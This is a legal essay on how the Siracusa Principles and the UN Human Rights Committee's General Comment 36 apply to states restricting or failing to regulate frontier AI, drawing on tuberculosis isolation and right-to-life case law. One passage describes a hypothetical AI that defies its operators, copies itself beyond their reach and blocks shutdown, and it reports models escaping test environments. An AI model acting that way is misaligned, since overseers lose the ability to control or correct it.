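# The Siracusa Principles and the Right to Life as Standards for State Action on Catastrophic AI Risk

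## What are the Siracusa Principles and General Comment 36, and why apply them to AI risk?

The Siracusa Principles, written by a group of legal experts in 1984, set out the conditions under which a government may restrict or suspend human rights. General Comment 36 is a 2018 document on the right to life by the Human Rights Committee, a UN body of independent experts. It sets out when a government violates that right by killing and when it does so by failing to stop others from killing. Both texts interpret the same treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant).

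Neither text mentions frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), but both are relevant because governments now have to decide how far to let its development go. A state that licenses, caps or halts AI development restricts what people may do and may owe them a justification under the Covenant, but if it leaves developers alone, it may be failing to protect people the technology could kill.

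### The treaty and the committee that interprets it

The UN General Assembly adopted the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) on 16 December 1966, and it came into force in 1976. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 175 parties as of 30 April 2026. Those states have accepted binding obligations to the people under their jurisdiction, covering rights that include free expression, peaceful assembly, freedom of movement and fair trial. Under Article 6, every human being has the right to life, the law must protect that right, and no one may take a life arbitrarily.

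Wording that short needs interpretation, and much of it comes from the Human Rights Committee. Its 18 members, whom the states parties elect for four-year terms, examine reports from governments, consider complaints and write general comments, according to the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Human Rights Committee*. The Committee is separate from the Human Rights Council, which is made up of states and replaced the Commission on Human Rights, also a body of states.

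A general comment is the Committee's published interpretation of an article of the Covenant. States do not ratify general comments, so they are not binding in the way the treaty is, but they carry much more weight than one opinion among many. *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, an essay on the Committee's members, cites the Diallo case, in which the International Court of Justice stressed the importance of the Committee's general comments and its decisions on complaints. The Court held in that 2010 judgment that it should give the Committee's interpretation great weight, though it had no duty to adopt it. States also feel free to disagree with the Committee. In 2017, for instance, the United States objected to the draft of General Comment 36 over how far a state's duties extend beyond its territory. A government does not breach the Covenant merely by rejecting the Committee's interpretation,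 but it needs to offer a better one.

### Where the two texts came from

The Siracusa Principles grew out of concern that governments were declaring unwarranted states of emergency to repress their own people, often on the pretext of a threat to the nation. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984), this concern led the American branch of the Commission, a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers, to call a meeting of experts. Thirty-one specialists in international law met in Siracusa, Sicily, from 30 April to 4 May 1984. They came from countries including Chile, Hungary, India, Kuwait, Norway and the United States, and from the UN's human rights centre and the International Labour Organisation. They produced 76 numbered paragraphs, half on restrictions in ordinary times and half on emergencies.

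No state negotiated the Siracusa Principles. The Netherlands brought them to the UN in a diplomatic note on 24 August 1984, asking the Secretary-General to circulate them to the Commission on Human Rights. The UN issued the note and principles together on 28 September as document E/CN.4/1985/4, titled *Status of the International Covenants on Human Rights* (UN Commission on Human Rights, 1984). The Dutch government thought it would be useful for members of the UN's human rights bodies to know the principles and to study them "if they so wish". The UN circulated the document without endorsing it. Later labels can wrongly suggest that a UN body wrote the principles. For example, the University of Minnesota's online copy is labelled as the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985).

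The participants considered the principles to reflect international law as it stood, except for certain recommendations, which they marked with "should" instead of "shall". Copies of the text sometimes differ on this verb. In the UN document, ordinary courts "should" keep their jurisdiction during an emergency over complaints about rights that no state may suspend, but the Minnesota copy has "shall", which turns a recommendation into a statement of law. The UN version is the safer one to follow. Even there, "shall" records what 31 experts believed the law to be, and a court or government that doubts them has to consult the Covenant itself.

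General Comment 36 has a more official origin than the Siracusa Principles, because the Covenant itself gives the UN Human Rights Committee the job of writing general comments. Work began in 2015 and took more than three years. States, civil society groups, academics and national human rights institutions could comment on drafts, as the Center for Global Law and Justice's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* describes. The Committee adopted the text at its October-November 2018 session. The Committee's *General comment No. 36* replaced two older comments on the right to life, No. 6 of 1982 and No. 14 of 1984, which dealt with nuclear weapons.

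Some of General Comment 36's 70 paragraphs deal with subjects related to AI. The Committee wanted states to prepare, where necessary, for disasters including "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". It held that no one should develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. It also called on states to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A general-purpose model that a private company trains and sells is neither a cyberattack nor one of these weapons, although someone might use it to launch or build one.

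### Limitation and derogation

Under human rights law, a state can lawfully cut back a Covenant right in two ways. The ordinary way is a limitation, a restriction that the Covenant permits at any time on grounds it lists. Under article 19, for example, a state may restrict freedom of expression by law where necessary to protect, among other things, national security, public health or the rights of other people. A statute against publishing instructions for making a nerve agent would be a limitation. The right stays in force, and each restriction must meet criteria that the Siracusa participants spelled out, including necessity and proportionality.

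Derogation goes further than limitation. Under article 4, a state may suspend some of its obligations for a time if it faces a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and officially proclaims it. A government that barred everyone from leaving their homes for a month, for example, might need to derogate from freedom of movement. Under the Siracusa Principles, if an ordinary limitation would deal with the danger, derogation is not strictly required and so is not lawful. Because derogation is temporary, a permanent licensing scheme for large AI models would have to be justified as a limitation. An emergency order to shut down data centres might be lawful as a limitation or as a derogation, depending on which rights it restricted and how severely.

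The right to life is one of the rights that allow no derogation, so a government cannot proclaim an AI emergency and then treat people's lives as expendable. Article 6 also has no list of permitted limitations. The right is still not absolute, because Article 6 bans *arbitrary* killing, and the Committee accepts that some killing, such as lethal force strictly necessary in self-defence, is not arbitrary.

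### Respecting life and protecting it

Article 6 also places two duties on the state. It must respect life, which means its police, soldiers and officials must not kill arbitrarily, and it must protect life from threats by everyone else, including companies. The state fails to respect life when a police officer shoots a fleeing suspect who threatens nobody. If patients die in a private hospital that no inspector ever visited, the more likely complaint is that the state failed to protect life. Lawyers often call these duties negative and positive obligations, and Vasilka Sancin, an international lawyer at the University of Ljubljana, and her colleagues have used those terms to study AI and the right to life.

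The duty to protect is a duty of due diligence, so a state that took reasonable steps has not violated article 6 merely because someone died. In the view of the UN Human Rights Committee, the duty also extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may be in violation even if the threat never results in a death. This second point matters more here, because without it a complaint about a catastrophe that has not happened would fail at the start.

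Both duties can apply to AI. If an army deploys an autonomous weapon that kills civilians, the duty to respect life is the main one at issue. But private companies build most frontier AI, so a state's response to catastrophic risk falls largely under the duty to protect life.

### What counts as catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk here means the risk that AI causes mass deaths, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of human control. This differs from the better-known term, existential risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025), the fullest legal argument on the subject, uses Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes both human extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would probably not meet that definition, because humanity would recover, but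 it plainly matters for the right to life. A future in which everyone survives under permanent machine rule might be existential in Bostrom's sense, but article 6 would be hard to apply to it.

In a misuse case, a small group that wants to cause mass death but lacks the expertise might use a frontier model to choose a pathogen, make it more transmissible and get past the laboratory steps where they would otherwise have failed. They release it, and millions die. Most of this fits existing legal categories, because the killers are human and what they did is a crime everywhere. The remaining question is whether the state should have done more about the tool they used.

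Losing control of an AI system could kill people without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains a model to pursue long tasks with little supervision. The model starts to act against its operators' instructions, copies itself to machines they cannot reach and blocks their attempts to shut it down. People die when it takes over the power and water systems they depend on. The first steps are no longer hypothetical. UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that models of theirs broke out of testing environments. Those incidents are far from mass death, and how foreseeable the remaining steps are is still disputed. Deaths without a human killer may still count as deprivation of life, because the Committee includes foreseeable and preventable deaths caused by an act or omission, and the company's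 decision to train and run the model is such an act.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, Reuters (2026) reported. A week later, in an open letter, he called the companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". These statements carry political weight and make it harder for a government to claim it was not warned. They do not settle what article 6 requires, because Türk's office does not have the Committee's role under the Covenant.

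### Two complaints against one state

Legal writers disagree about how much of this is already law. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper mainly about legal rights for AI systems, treats it as settled that people have a right to have their governments protect them from catastrophic harm by AI, and cites article 6 among its authorities. Druzin and colleagues are more careful. They found a gap in the literature on whether states have any international obligation to address AI as an existential risk, and they argue that states do. In their view, the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delaying action against serious or irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law and, read together with the right to life, obliges states to regulate. Their account of the legal position is more accurate. The Committee reads the Covenant as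 requiring states to protect people from dangerous companies. Scholars have concluded from this that the duty covers the possible extinction of humanity by AI, but a state could contest each step.

The Siracusa criteria apply to any limitation of a Covenant right, whatever the technology, so they cover restrictions on speech about AI. It is less clear which AI activities count as exercising a Covenant right. Publishing a paper on training methods surely does, but running a very large training job in a data centre may not, and the argument that it does depends on an analogy with research and expression.

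Suppose a state forbids anyone to publish the weights of its most capable models (the numbers a person would need to run a copy) but lets companies keep training bigger ones. A researcher complains under article 19 that the ban violates freedom of expression. A resident complains under article 6 that the same law does too little, because it leaves the most dangerous activity unrestricted.

These complaints need not contradict each other. Protecting the rights of others, including the right to life, is one ground for restricting expression, so the duty to protect life can provide the reason a restriction needs. The Committee also requires only reasonable measures, which should leave a government some choice among actions that are neither required nor forbidden.

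The evidence each side must provide could narrow that choice. Under the Siracusa Principles, the state bears the burden of justifying a limitation and must show on objective grounds that it is needed. The resident has to show that the threat was reasonably foreseeable, a phrase the Committee has not defined precisely. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that experts have reached no consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. A government might therefore lose a case brought by the researcher because it could not prove the danger well enough, then lose one brought by the resident because it should have foreseen that danger.

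## How does the Siracusa test work, criterion by criterion?

A state that restricts a Covenant right must meet every Siracusa criterion, so a ban with an excellent purpose still fails if it has no basis in law. The criteria are in the first 18 paragraphs of the UN Economic and Social Council copy. The drafters did not set them out as a numbered test, and some overlap, but they amount to five requirements: a basis in law, a legitimate aim, necessity, the least intrusive means and a way to challenge the restriction. Article 19, on freedom of expression, uses the word "restrictions" instead of "limitations", but the criteria cover both, because a footnote in another copy, the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), defines limitations to include restrictions.

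### The five criteria

A restriction needs a basis in national law that applies generally, is consistent with the Covenant and is already in force (paragraphs 5 and 15). A minister's telephone order to close a newspaper has no such basis, and a statute passed a week later does not make the order valid. The law must also be clear and accessible to everyone (paragraph 17), and neither arbitrary nor unreasonable (paragraph 16). A published statute against "harmful publications" would be accessible but probably not clear, because editors could not tell from it what to leave out.

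The state must also have a legitimate aim and rely on a ground listed in the article that protects the right in question (10). It may not add grounds of its own (1) or use a restriction for a purpose other than the one the law gives (6). Governments do break this last rule. Friedman and Gostin report in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies* that authorities in Zambia and elsewhere banned political protests under the guise of controlling COVID-19.

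Necessity is harder to judge. Under paragraph 10, a necessary limitation responds to "a pressing public or social need" and is proportionate to its aim, and any assessment of necessity must rest on "objective considerations". A government therefore has to support its alarm, however sincere, with facts that outsiders could check. The Siracusa Principles do not specify how likely or how grave a harm must be for the need to prevent it to be pressing.

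Under paragraph 11, a state may use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires. This requirement is distinct from proportionality, since a measure can satisfy paragraph 11 and still be disproportionate. Suppose that closing every place of worship in a city for a year were the only way to prevent a few mild infections. The closure would satisfy paragraph 11, but its harm would far outweigh its benefit. The outcome also depends on how the state describes its purpose. Preventing every infection would require severe measures, whereas masks might be enough to keep hospitals from overflowing. Paragraph 11 does not stop a government from choosing the more ambitious description, but the resulting measure must still be proportionate.

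People must be able to challenge a limitation that the state applies abusively, and to get a remedy (8). The law itself has to provide the safeguards and remedies (18), so an official's promise to hear complaints would not be enough.

The state must justify a limitation (12), so the person who complains does not have to prove that a ban was needless. Paragraph 3 also calls for limitation clauses to be read strictly and in favour of the right. The state should therefore lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. The state also must not apply a limitation arbitrarily (7) or discriminate on grounds such as race, religion or political opinion (9). A curfew that covered only one ethnic group's district would normally fail for discrimination, even if the disease were real and curfews worked.

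Some articles of the Covenant, including those on assembly and association, permit only restrictions that are necessary "in a democratic society". Where those words appear, the state must also show that the limitation does not impair the democratic functioning of society (Principles 19 and 20). Article 19 of the Covenant does not contain those words.

### Which grounds a state may rely on

The Siracusa Principles define the grounds for limiting rights more narrowly than politicians tend to use them. A state may invoke public health to deal with a serious threat to the health of the population or of individuals, and its measures must aim specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick and injured (25). It must also have due regard to the World Health Organization's international health regulations (26). Because this ground includes injury, it covers more than infectious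 disease.

National security has the narrowest definition. A state may invoke it only to protect the nation's existence, territorial integrity or political independence "against force or threat of force" (29), and not to prevent local or relatively isolated threats to law and order (30). A natural epidemic would not qualify, however deadly, since nobody is using or threatening force.

Public safety covers danger to people's safety, life or physical integrity, as well as serious damage to their property (33). This definition fits a chemical leak or a collapsing dam. The Covenant lists public safety as a reason to limit assembly and association, but not as a reason to limit expression under article 19. A government that wanted to stop someone from publishing dangerous instructions would therefore need another ground, perhaps public order, which the Siracusa Principles define loosely as the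 rules that ensure the functioning of society (22).

It could also point to the rights of others, which include rights outside the Covenant (35). When a Covenant right conflicts with one of these outside rights, paragraph 36 recommends recognising that the Covenant protects the most fundamental rights, and giving special weight to those that it does not allow states to limit. The right to life is one of those, so it ought to weigh heavily. But expression and life are both Covenant rights, so applying paragraph 36 to a conflict between them extends the text.

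The Siracusa Principles allow states "a certain margin of discretion" on public morals (27) but mention none for health, security or safety. A government that limits rights on any of those three grounds therefore has little support in the text for asking a court simply to trust its judgment.

### How the Human Rights Committee refined the test

The Committee has since included much of this in its own general comments, which gives the criteria more authority. *Limitations on human rights in the context of drug-resistant tuberculosis* (Amon, Girard and Keshavjee, 2009) lists General Comment 27 among the texts that support and develop the Principles.

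General Comment 27, the Committee's 1999 comment on freedom of movement, splits necessity into three parts. A restriction must be appropriate for its protective function, be the least intrusive instrument that might achieve the result, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The first part is a useful addition, because the Siracusa Principles never state outright that a restriction has to work. The Committee also wanted laws to set precise criteria and not leave officials with unfettered discretion, and it required proportionality both in the law itself and in how officials and courts apply it. Its example of a restriction that fails the test is a state stopping someone from leaving the country merely because that person holds state secrets.

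General Comment 34, on freedom of expression, followed in 2011 and sets a stricter standard of proof than the "objective considerations" of paragraph 10. The Committee held that a state must show the precise nature of the threat in a specific and individualised way, and a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. It also declined to measure freedom of expression by a "margin of appreciation", the room for judgment that the European Court of Human Rights leaves to governments. A state with good general evidence that a type of publication is dangerous could satisfy the Siracusa wording but still fall short of General Comment 34 if it could not connect the particular publication to a particular harm.

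### Where the five-point list comes from

Most people who meet the Siracusa Principles in public health meet a list of five bullet points that is not in the 1984 text. An early version appeared in a World Health Organization (WHO) booklet by Nygren-Krug (2002), in *25 Questions and Answers on Health and Human Rights*. Question 13 was what happens when protecting public health requires restricting human rights, and the answer was that a restriction must:

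- have a basis in law and follow it;
- serve a legitimate objective of general interest;
- be strictly necessary in a democratic society to achieve that objective;
- be the least intrusive and restrictive means available;
- not be arbitrary, meaning unreasonable or discriminatory.

She added, outside the list, that restrictions should be of limited duration and subject to review. Five years later, WHO's *Guidance on human rights and involuntary detention* (2007) repeated the five points and added to the last that the restriction must be "based on scientific evidence". Boggio, Zignol and colleagues (2008) used this version of the list in *Limitations on human rights*. They cited as an example Lawrence Gostin's 2000 textbook on public-health law, so this version may be older than the WHO booklet. Amon and colleagues expanded the list to six points, adding limited duration, respect for human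 dignity and review.

The digest differs from the original in ways that could change the test's result. It requires only a "legitimate objective of general interest", which is looser than the original's requirement of a ground listed in the relevant article. It applies the words "in a democratic society" to every right, although the Covenant attaches them only to some. Proportionality and the state's burden of justification have no separate entries. The digest also adds the words "scientific evidence", which are not in the original criteria but are a fair reading of "objective considerations" when the threat is a disease.

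Limited duration matters more, because the 1984 text requires it of emergency measures but not of ordinary limitations. A reader relying on the digest might conclude that no permanent law can pass the test, so that even the licensing of pharmacies or explosives would fail if it touched a Covenant right. Under the original text, a permanent law can pass for as long as it is needed.

### A worked case: isolating tuberculosis patients

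The test has had its most thorough public trial in cases of drug-resistant tuberculosis. Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (MDR-TB) does not respond to the two most powerful drugs, and the extensively drug-resistant form (XDR-TB) also resists several of the reserve drugs. In one outbreak in Tugela Ferry, South Africa, XDR-TB killed 52 of the 53 HIV-positive patients it infected. In its 2007 guidance, WHO accepted that a state may have to confine a patient who wilfully refuses treatment and endangers the public, but only as a last resort, after all voluntary measures have failed.

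Boggio and colleagues, most of whom worked at WHO, argued that compulsory isolation can meet the criteria. Amon and colleagues replied that few would disagree in theory, then examined what South Africa was doing. Draft government guidelines called for isolating every patient with either form for at least six months. In March 2009, a legal charity counted about 1,700 people in isolation facilities, some of them children.

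**Basis in law.** According to Boggio and colleagues, a state needs a statute that sets out who may be confined, on what criteria, who decides and how. A South African regulation described in very general terms when a medical officer could order confinement. It did not provide for routine legal representation or regular access to a court, and health workers made ad hoc decisions. Amon and colleagues concluded that the regulation failed this criterion.

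**Legitimate aim.** Nobody disputed that the aim was legitimate. XDR-TB is a serious threat to the health of the population and isolation is specifically aimed at preventing disease, so the case fits paragraph 25.

**Necessity.** The state has to show that the person it confines is dangerous, not merely that the disease is. Boggio and colleagues distinguished between patients with confirmed lung infection, people with long exposure to an infectious patient, and people merely at risk of exposure. They thought a state could confine someone on suspicion only for as long as it took to find out whether the suspicion was correct. South Africa's practice is hard to describe as a response to objective considerations. Facilities held some patients for up to two years and released others after six months to free their beds, in both cases without assessing whether they were still infectious. A diagnosis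 could take eight weeks and a bed another four to six, so patients lived in the community while they were infectious and were confined when they might no longer have been infectious.

**Least intrusive means.** Most of the people in isolation had not refused treatment and could have been treated in other ways. In neighbouring Lesotho, community health workers visited patients at home twice a day with drugs and support. The programme was treating 155 people with MDR-TB by July 2008, and it reported that September that close to 100% were keeping to their treatment. During an outbreak in the early 1990s, New York City offered money, transport vouchers and housing to patients who had stopped taking their drugs, and detained fewer than half of them. Amon and colleagues argued from such programmes that the choice between public health and human rights was largely false.

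The Lesotho results were early, though, and they covered the less dangerous form of the disease. The evidence for XDR-TB was thinner. A pilot in KwaZulu-Natal treated 13 patients with XDR-TB and 24 with MDR-TB at home, and had so far found very little transmission. Singh, Upshur and Padayatchi (2007), in *XDR-TB in South Africa*, had taken the opposite view. They discussed a judgment against Sweden for isolating a man with HIV, in which the court held that the authorities should first have considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. They still thought forced isolation might be proportionate for XDR-TB and some MDR-TB, because less severe measures might not protect the public. But their argument supports confining only a patient for whom home treatment has failed or clearly would fail, not everyone with the diagnosis before offering them anything else.

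**Challenge and remedy.** Some detainees went to court, but two of the four patients who brought one case died before it ended. Patients had to start a challenge themselves, whereas Amon and colleagues read international law as requiring automatic review, with the authorities having to justify continued detention at each hearing. A lawsuit is not an effective remedy under paragraph 18 if the claimant is likely to die before it ends.

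South Africa's policy was also hard to reconcile with the ban on arbitrary and discriminatory treatment, because patients who could afford private doctors stayed at home. The policy therefore clearly met one criterion and failed the others, even though the disease was among the deadliest a health ministry could face.

Kavanagh, Gostin and Stephens (2020), in *Tuberculosis, human rights, and law reform*, compared the laws of 20 countries with a heavy burden of tuberculosis. Most did not guarantee both clear criteria for forced isolation and a fair process. South Africa, which had since changed its rules, was a rare exception. Its officials had to consider the particular patient's circumstances and the likelihood of transmission, offer counselling first and obtain a court order that the patient could appeal. More than thirty years after the Siracusa meeting, many states had not met even the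 requirement of clear law, which is the easiest to satisfy. Kavanagh and colleagues pointed out, however, that weak laws do not prove that officials behave arbitrarily.

What counts as necessary also changes with the science. The *National Tuberculosis Coalition of America Guidelines for Respiratory Isolation and Restrictions* (Shah, Dansky and colleagues, 2024) advise lifting restrictions in most cases after five days of effective treatment. Until then, they recommend reassessing each patient at least weekly and allowing most patients outdoor activities and some essential indoor ones. They allow longer restrictions for some drug-resistant cases, and the five days count only if the drugs work against the patient's strain. Many of South Africa's detainees could not get drugs that did. Even so, a fixed six-month rule would be much harder to defend today.

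### How much evidence is enough?

Tuberculosis suits the test because doctors have studied it for more than a century and can compare one measure with another. A new threat has no such record. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when an estimated 2.6 billion people were under some form of lockdown, Sun (2020) argued in *Applying Siracusa* that the Principles are difficult to put into practice in a health crisis because they apply to every kind of emergency. With a new disease, nobody yet knows how it spreads, how severe it is or which treatments work, so it is extremely hard to tell an evidence-based response from an arbitrary one.

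The Siracusa Principles require a state to justify its measures on objective considerations, but they do not specify whether that means proof, a probability or a reasonable suspicion. If the standard is proof, the government has to wait while people die. If suspicion is enough, almost any restriction passes in the first weeks of an outbreak, when governments are most tempted to overreach.

Paragraph 11 has a similar gap. Applying it requires ranking measures from mild to severe, but the Principles contain no scale for comparing measures that restrict different rights of different people, such as confining everyone at home for a month and tracking infected people's movements for a year.

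Sun wanted the Human Rights Committee to write a general comment on public health emergencies, covering the necessity and proportionality of state responses and the misuse of emergency powers.

Friedman and Gostin were equally critical, though Gostin had helped to draft the Principles in 1984. They thought COVID-19 showed that the Principles were not specific enough and were too narrow, because they covered only civil and political rights. Their main complaint was that states faced very little accountability. Governments in Egypt, Russia, Bangladesh and elsewhere had arrested health workers and journalists who criticised the official response, and a more precise test would not have prevented those arrests.

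The *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2023) set out in detail what evidence a state needs for its measures. The International Commission of Jurists, which is outside the UN, developed them with the Global Health Law Consortium over three years, with contributions from more than 150 people. Under paragraph 15.2, a state must base its measures on a risk assessment that uses the best available evidence, even when the science is inconclusive. Independent scientific bodies with a range of opinions must review that assessment, and the state must lift a measure as soon as continuing review no longer supports it, for instance because a less restrictive alternative has appeared.

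Paragraph 17 allows a state to take precautions when the assessment is inconclusive but the emergency could seriously harm life or health. The state must choose the least restrictive measure that gives an appropriate level of protection, involve the public in deciding that the risk is serious, publish its reasons and keep the decision under review. The paragraph does not oblige a state to act early.

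These rules set requirements for procedure instead of specifying how much evidence is enough. They contain no probability threshold, and "appropriate level" of protection lets the government choose its own target, as paragraph 11 of the Siracusa text does. They are still an improvement, because a court can more easily check whether the government consulted independent scientists, published its reasoning and reconsidered when better data arrived than decide whether a 2% risk of disaster justified a lockdown. The International Commission of Jurists partly addressed ranking by making police powers and criminal penalties a last resort in enforcement, but it offered no general scale.

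The 2023 text also has limits. It covers emergencies that involve an illness or medical condition, whatever the source, so it would apply to an engineered pandemic but not to a long failure of the power grid. Its drafters also adopted a "progressive interpretation" of existing law, preferring the reading most protective of human rights wherever standards conflicted. A government could fairly object that some paragraphs describe the law as the drafters would like it to be. Friedman and Gostin, who support the document, conceded that it could do little about accountability by itself. They wanted UN bodies to endorse it, but the General Assembly left it out of its political declaration on pandemic preparedness.

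## What must a state do to protect life from dangerous private activities?

A government that does not regulate a dangerous industry has no restriction to justify under the Siracusa Principles, but it still has a duty to protect life. General Comment 36 sets out that duty in broad terms. Cases about household rubbish, mudslides and pesticides show more clearly what ministries and inspectors must do.

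### The duty in General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee interprets article 6's requirement that the law protect life as obliging states to adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private actors (paragraph 18). Paragraph 21 limits this duty to reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. Without that limit, the duty would be almost boundless, since cars, ladders and swimming pools all foreseeably kill people.

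Paragraph 21 also requires "continuous supervision" of private bodies whose work can kill, such as transport companies, hospitals and security firms. A state that licenses a hospital after one inspection and never returns has not done enough. The Committee cited Ximenes-Lopes v. Brazil, a 2006 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about a psychiatric patient who died in a private clinic that treated people for the public health system. The Committee gave its list only as examples and did not confine it to companies working for the state, so a government would have a fairly weak case for exempting an AI company on the ground that it performs no public service of that kind.

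Two other paragraphs look even more relevant to AI but carry less weight. Paragraph 26 covers general conditions in society that may threaten life, such as industrial accidents, gun violence and disease. It also contains the Committee's call for disaster planning, which extends to massive cyberattacks. If an AI system shut down a country's hospitals and power stations, paragraph 26 would apply no matter who launched the attack, but it is more about preparing for the disaster than controlling the system that caused it.

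In paragraph 62, on the environment, the Committee said that states should assess the environmental impact of activities, consult other states about those likely to do significant environmental harm, give people access to information about hazards, and pay due regard to the precautionary approach. It was concerned with both present and future generations. Each of these measures would make sense for frontier AI, but the Committee was drawing on international environmental law, including the 1992 Rio Declaration, and a government could reply that it has accepted nothing comparable for AI. Applying paragraph 62 to AI is therefore an argument by analogy. The Committee also wrote in paragraph 21 that states "must" take preventive measures, but in paragraphs 26 and 62 it mostly used "should", which normally indicates a recommendation.

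A state can violate article 6 even if nobody dies, according to paragraph 7. The Committee's authority for this rule is Chongwe v. Zambia, in which police shot and wounded an opposition politician. An attempt by state agents on one man's life is very different from an industry that might kill people in future. The wording of paragraph 7 covers both, since it refers to threats and life-threatening situations in general, but a government could fairly argue that Chongwe does not extend to such an industry.

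### Why the duty concerns conduct

Due diligence is judged by what a state does to prevent harm, not by whether harm occurs. Suppose inspectors visit a chemical plant every month, order repairs and check that the owner has made them, and then a flaw that nobody could have detected kills ten workers. The state has probably met its duty. The ban on torture is different because a state breaks it if its police torture anyone, however well they were trained.

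A court or committee has to ask what officials knew about the danger beforehand and what they did about it. The state must take more care when the danger is greater.

A government accused of failing in this duty may argue that officials neither knew nor should have known of the danger. This defence depends on how likely and how near a threat must be before the duty applies. The government may also show that it took reasonable measures, even though they failed. Or it may accept that it could have done more but argue that the extra measures would have cost too much, taken resources from more urgent work, or fallen outside its legal powers.

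Governments sometimes win such cases, as in Osman v. United Kingdom (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, after the school had told the police about the teacher's behaviour. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to life, because the police did not have enough information to know that the teacher was a real and immediate danger. It also held that courts must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, who have to choose between priorities. Paragraph 21 sets a very similar limit.

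### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, not the Covenant. Its judgments bind neither the Human Rights Committee nor states outside the Convention, so they are only persuasive in a Covenant case. They are persuasive partly because the two treaties protect life in similar words and partly because the Committee cites them. In General Comment 36, the Committee cited the Court's judgment in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) to support its reference to industrial accidents.

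The case concerned a municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. When it opened in the early 1970s, the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away. People with no other housing gradually built homes on the nearby slopes, until some lived fifty metres from the refuse. Rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it mixes with air. In May 1991 court-appointed experts reported that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. They wrote "May God preserve us", since the damage could be very substantial with homes so close.

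The four councils that used the tip received the report within weeks, and the prime minister's environment office urged the local authorities to fix the problems. But three of the councils asked a court to set the report aside, then let the proceedings lapse. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye applied for the temporary closure of the tip, and Istanbul City Council opposed the application. The city council was planning new sites, and the district had announced that dumping would stop on 15 May 1993. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and the refuse buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case.

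Turkey disputed the expert report, but no court had ever declared it invalid and later investigators confirmed it. The government also blamed Öneryıldız for living in the area illegally. The judges rejected this because the authorities had let him live there undisturbed for five years, charged him council tax and supplied his neighbourhood with services.

Turkey's best argument was that clearing slums and rebuilding a city's waste system takes years, and that judges should not dictate how to do it. The Court agreed that it should not substitute its own policy for the government's. But it found that installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective without diverting too much public money. The state lost largely because it had not installed such a system, which its own regulations required.

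Someone who can name a specific measure the state failed to take has a much stronger case than someone who objects to a whole policy. For example, a complaint that a government never inspected a dangerous AI laboratory would be easier to win than a complaint that it allowed the AI industry to exist.

The tip was not a private activity, however. The authorities had set up and authorised the site themselves, and the European Court of Human Rights counted this against them. In the same judgment, the Court applied the duty to dangerous activities "whether public or not", so private ownership would not have freed Turkey from responsibility, though it might have given Turkey a somewhat stronger defence.

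### Mudslides at Tyrnauz

Four years later the same court decided Budayeva and Others v. Russia (2008), a case about a natural hazard. Mudslides regularly threatened Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus, and a dam that held back the mud had been badly damaged in 1999. Scientists at a state institute repeatedly asked officials to repair the dam or at least set up observation posts to warn the town. The authorities did neither. In July 2000 a series of mudslides there killed eight people by the official count, including Vladimir Budayev, whose widow was one of the applicants.

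Governments get more latitude with natural hazards than with dangers that people create, and the Court allowed Russia to choose its own means of protecting the town. Russia still lost, because the hazard was recurrent, officials knew where it would strike, and they could not show that they had taken other measures instead of the ones they had neglected. The Court also applied the right to life to applicants who had survived, since the mud had plainly endangered them.

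An AI company's work is much closer to the rubbish tip than to a natural hazard, so a state could hardly claim the wider latitude that Russia had. But the observation posts show that when authorities cannot remove a danger in time, due diligence may still require them to warn people.

### Pesticides in Colonia Yerutí

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Norma Portillo Cáceres and others v Paraguay* (2019) is the only one of the three cases that involves both private companies and the Covenant, and it is the best guide to what the Committee would expect of a state that regulates AI. The following facts come from the complaint. Colonia Yerutí was a farming settlement of about 400 people on land that the state had distributed to small farmers. From about 2005, industrial soybean farms surrounded it and sprayed their crops from tractors and light aircraft.

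To limit the dangers of spraying, Paraguayan law required farms to get environmental permits, leave 100 metres between sprayed land and settlements, and plant thick hedges beside inhabited roads. The large farms did none of this. Each planting season, people in Yerutí fell ill with nausea, fever and skin lesions and complained to ministries and prosecutors, who never replied.

Rubén Portillo Cáceres, who was 26, became ill on 3 January 2011 and died three days later on the way to a hospital more than four hours away. In the following days, 22 other residents went to hospital with similar symptoms. Investigators found banned chemicals in the family's well. The environment ministry inspected two neighbouring soybean producers and found no buffer zone, no environmental permit and no technical adviser.

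The ministry told a local court that it lacked money and staff, and it accepted some responsibility. In April 2011 the court ordered the ministry and the plant-health agency to carry out their duties. According to the family, neither did, and the spraying continued.

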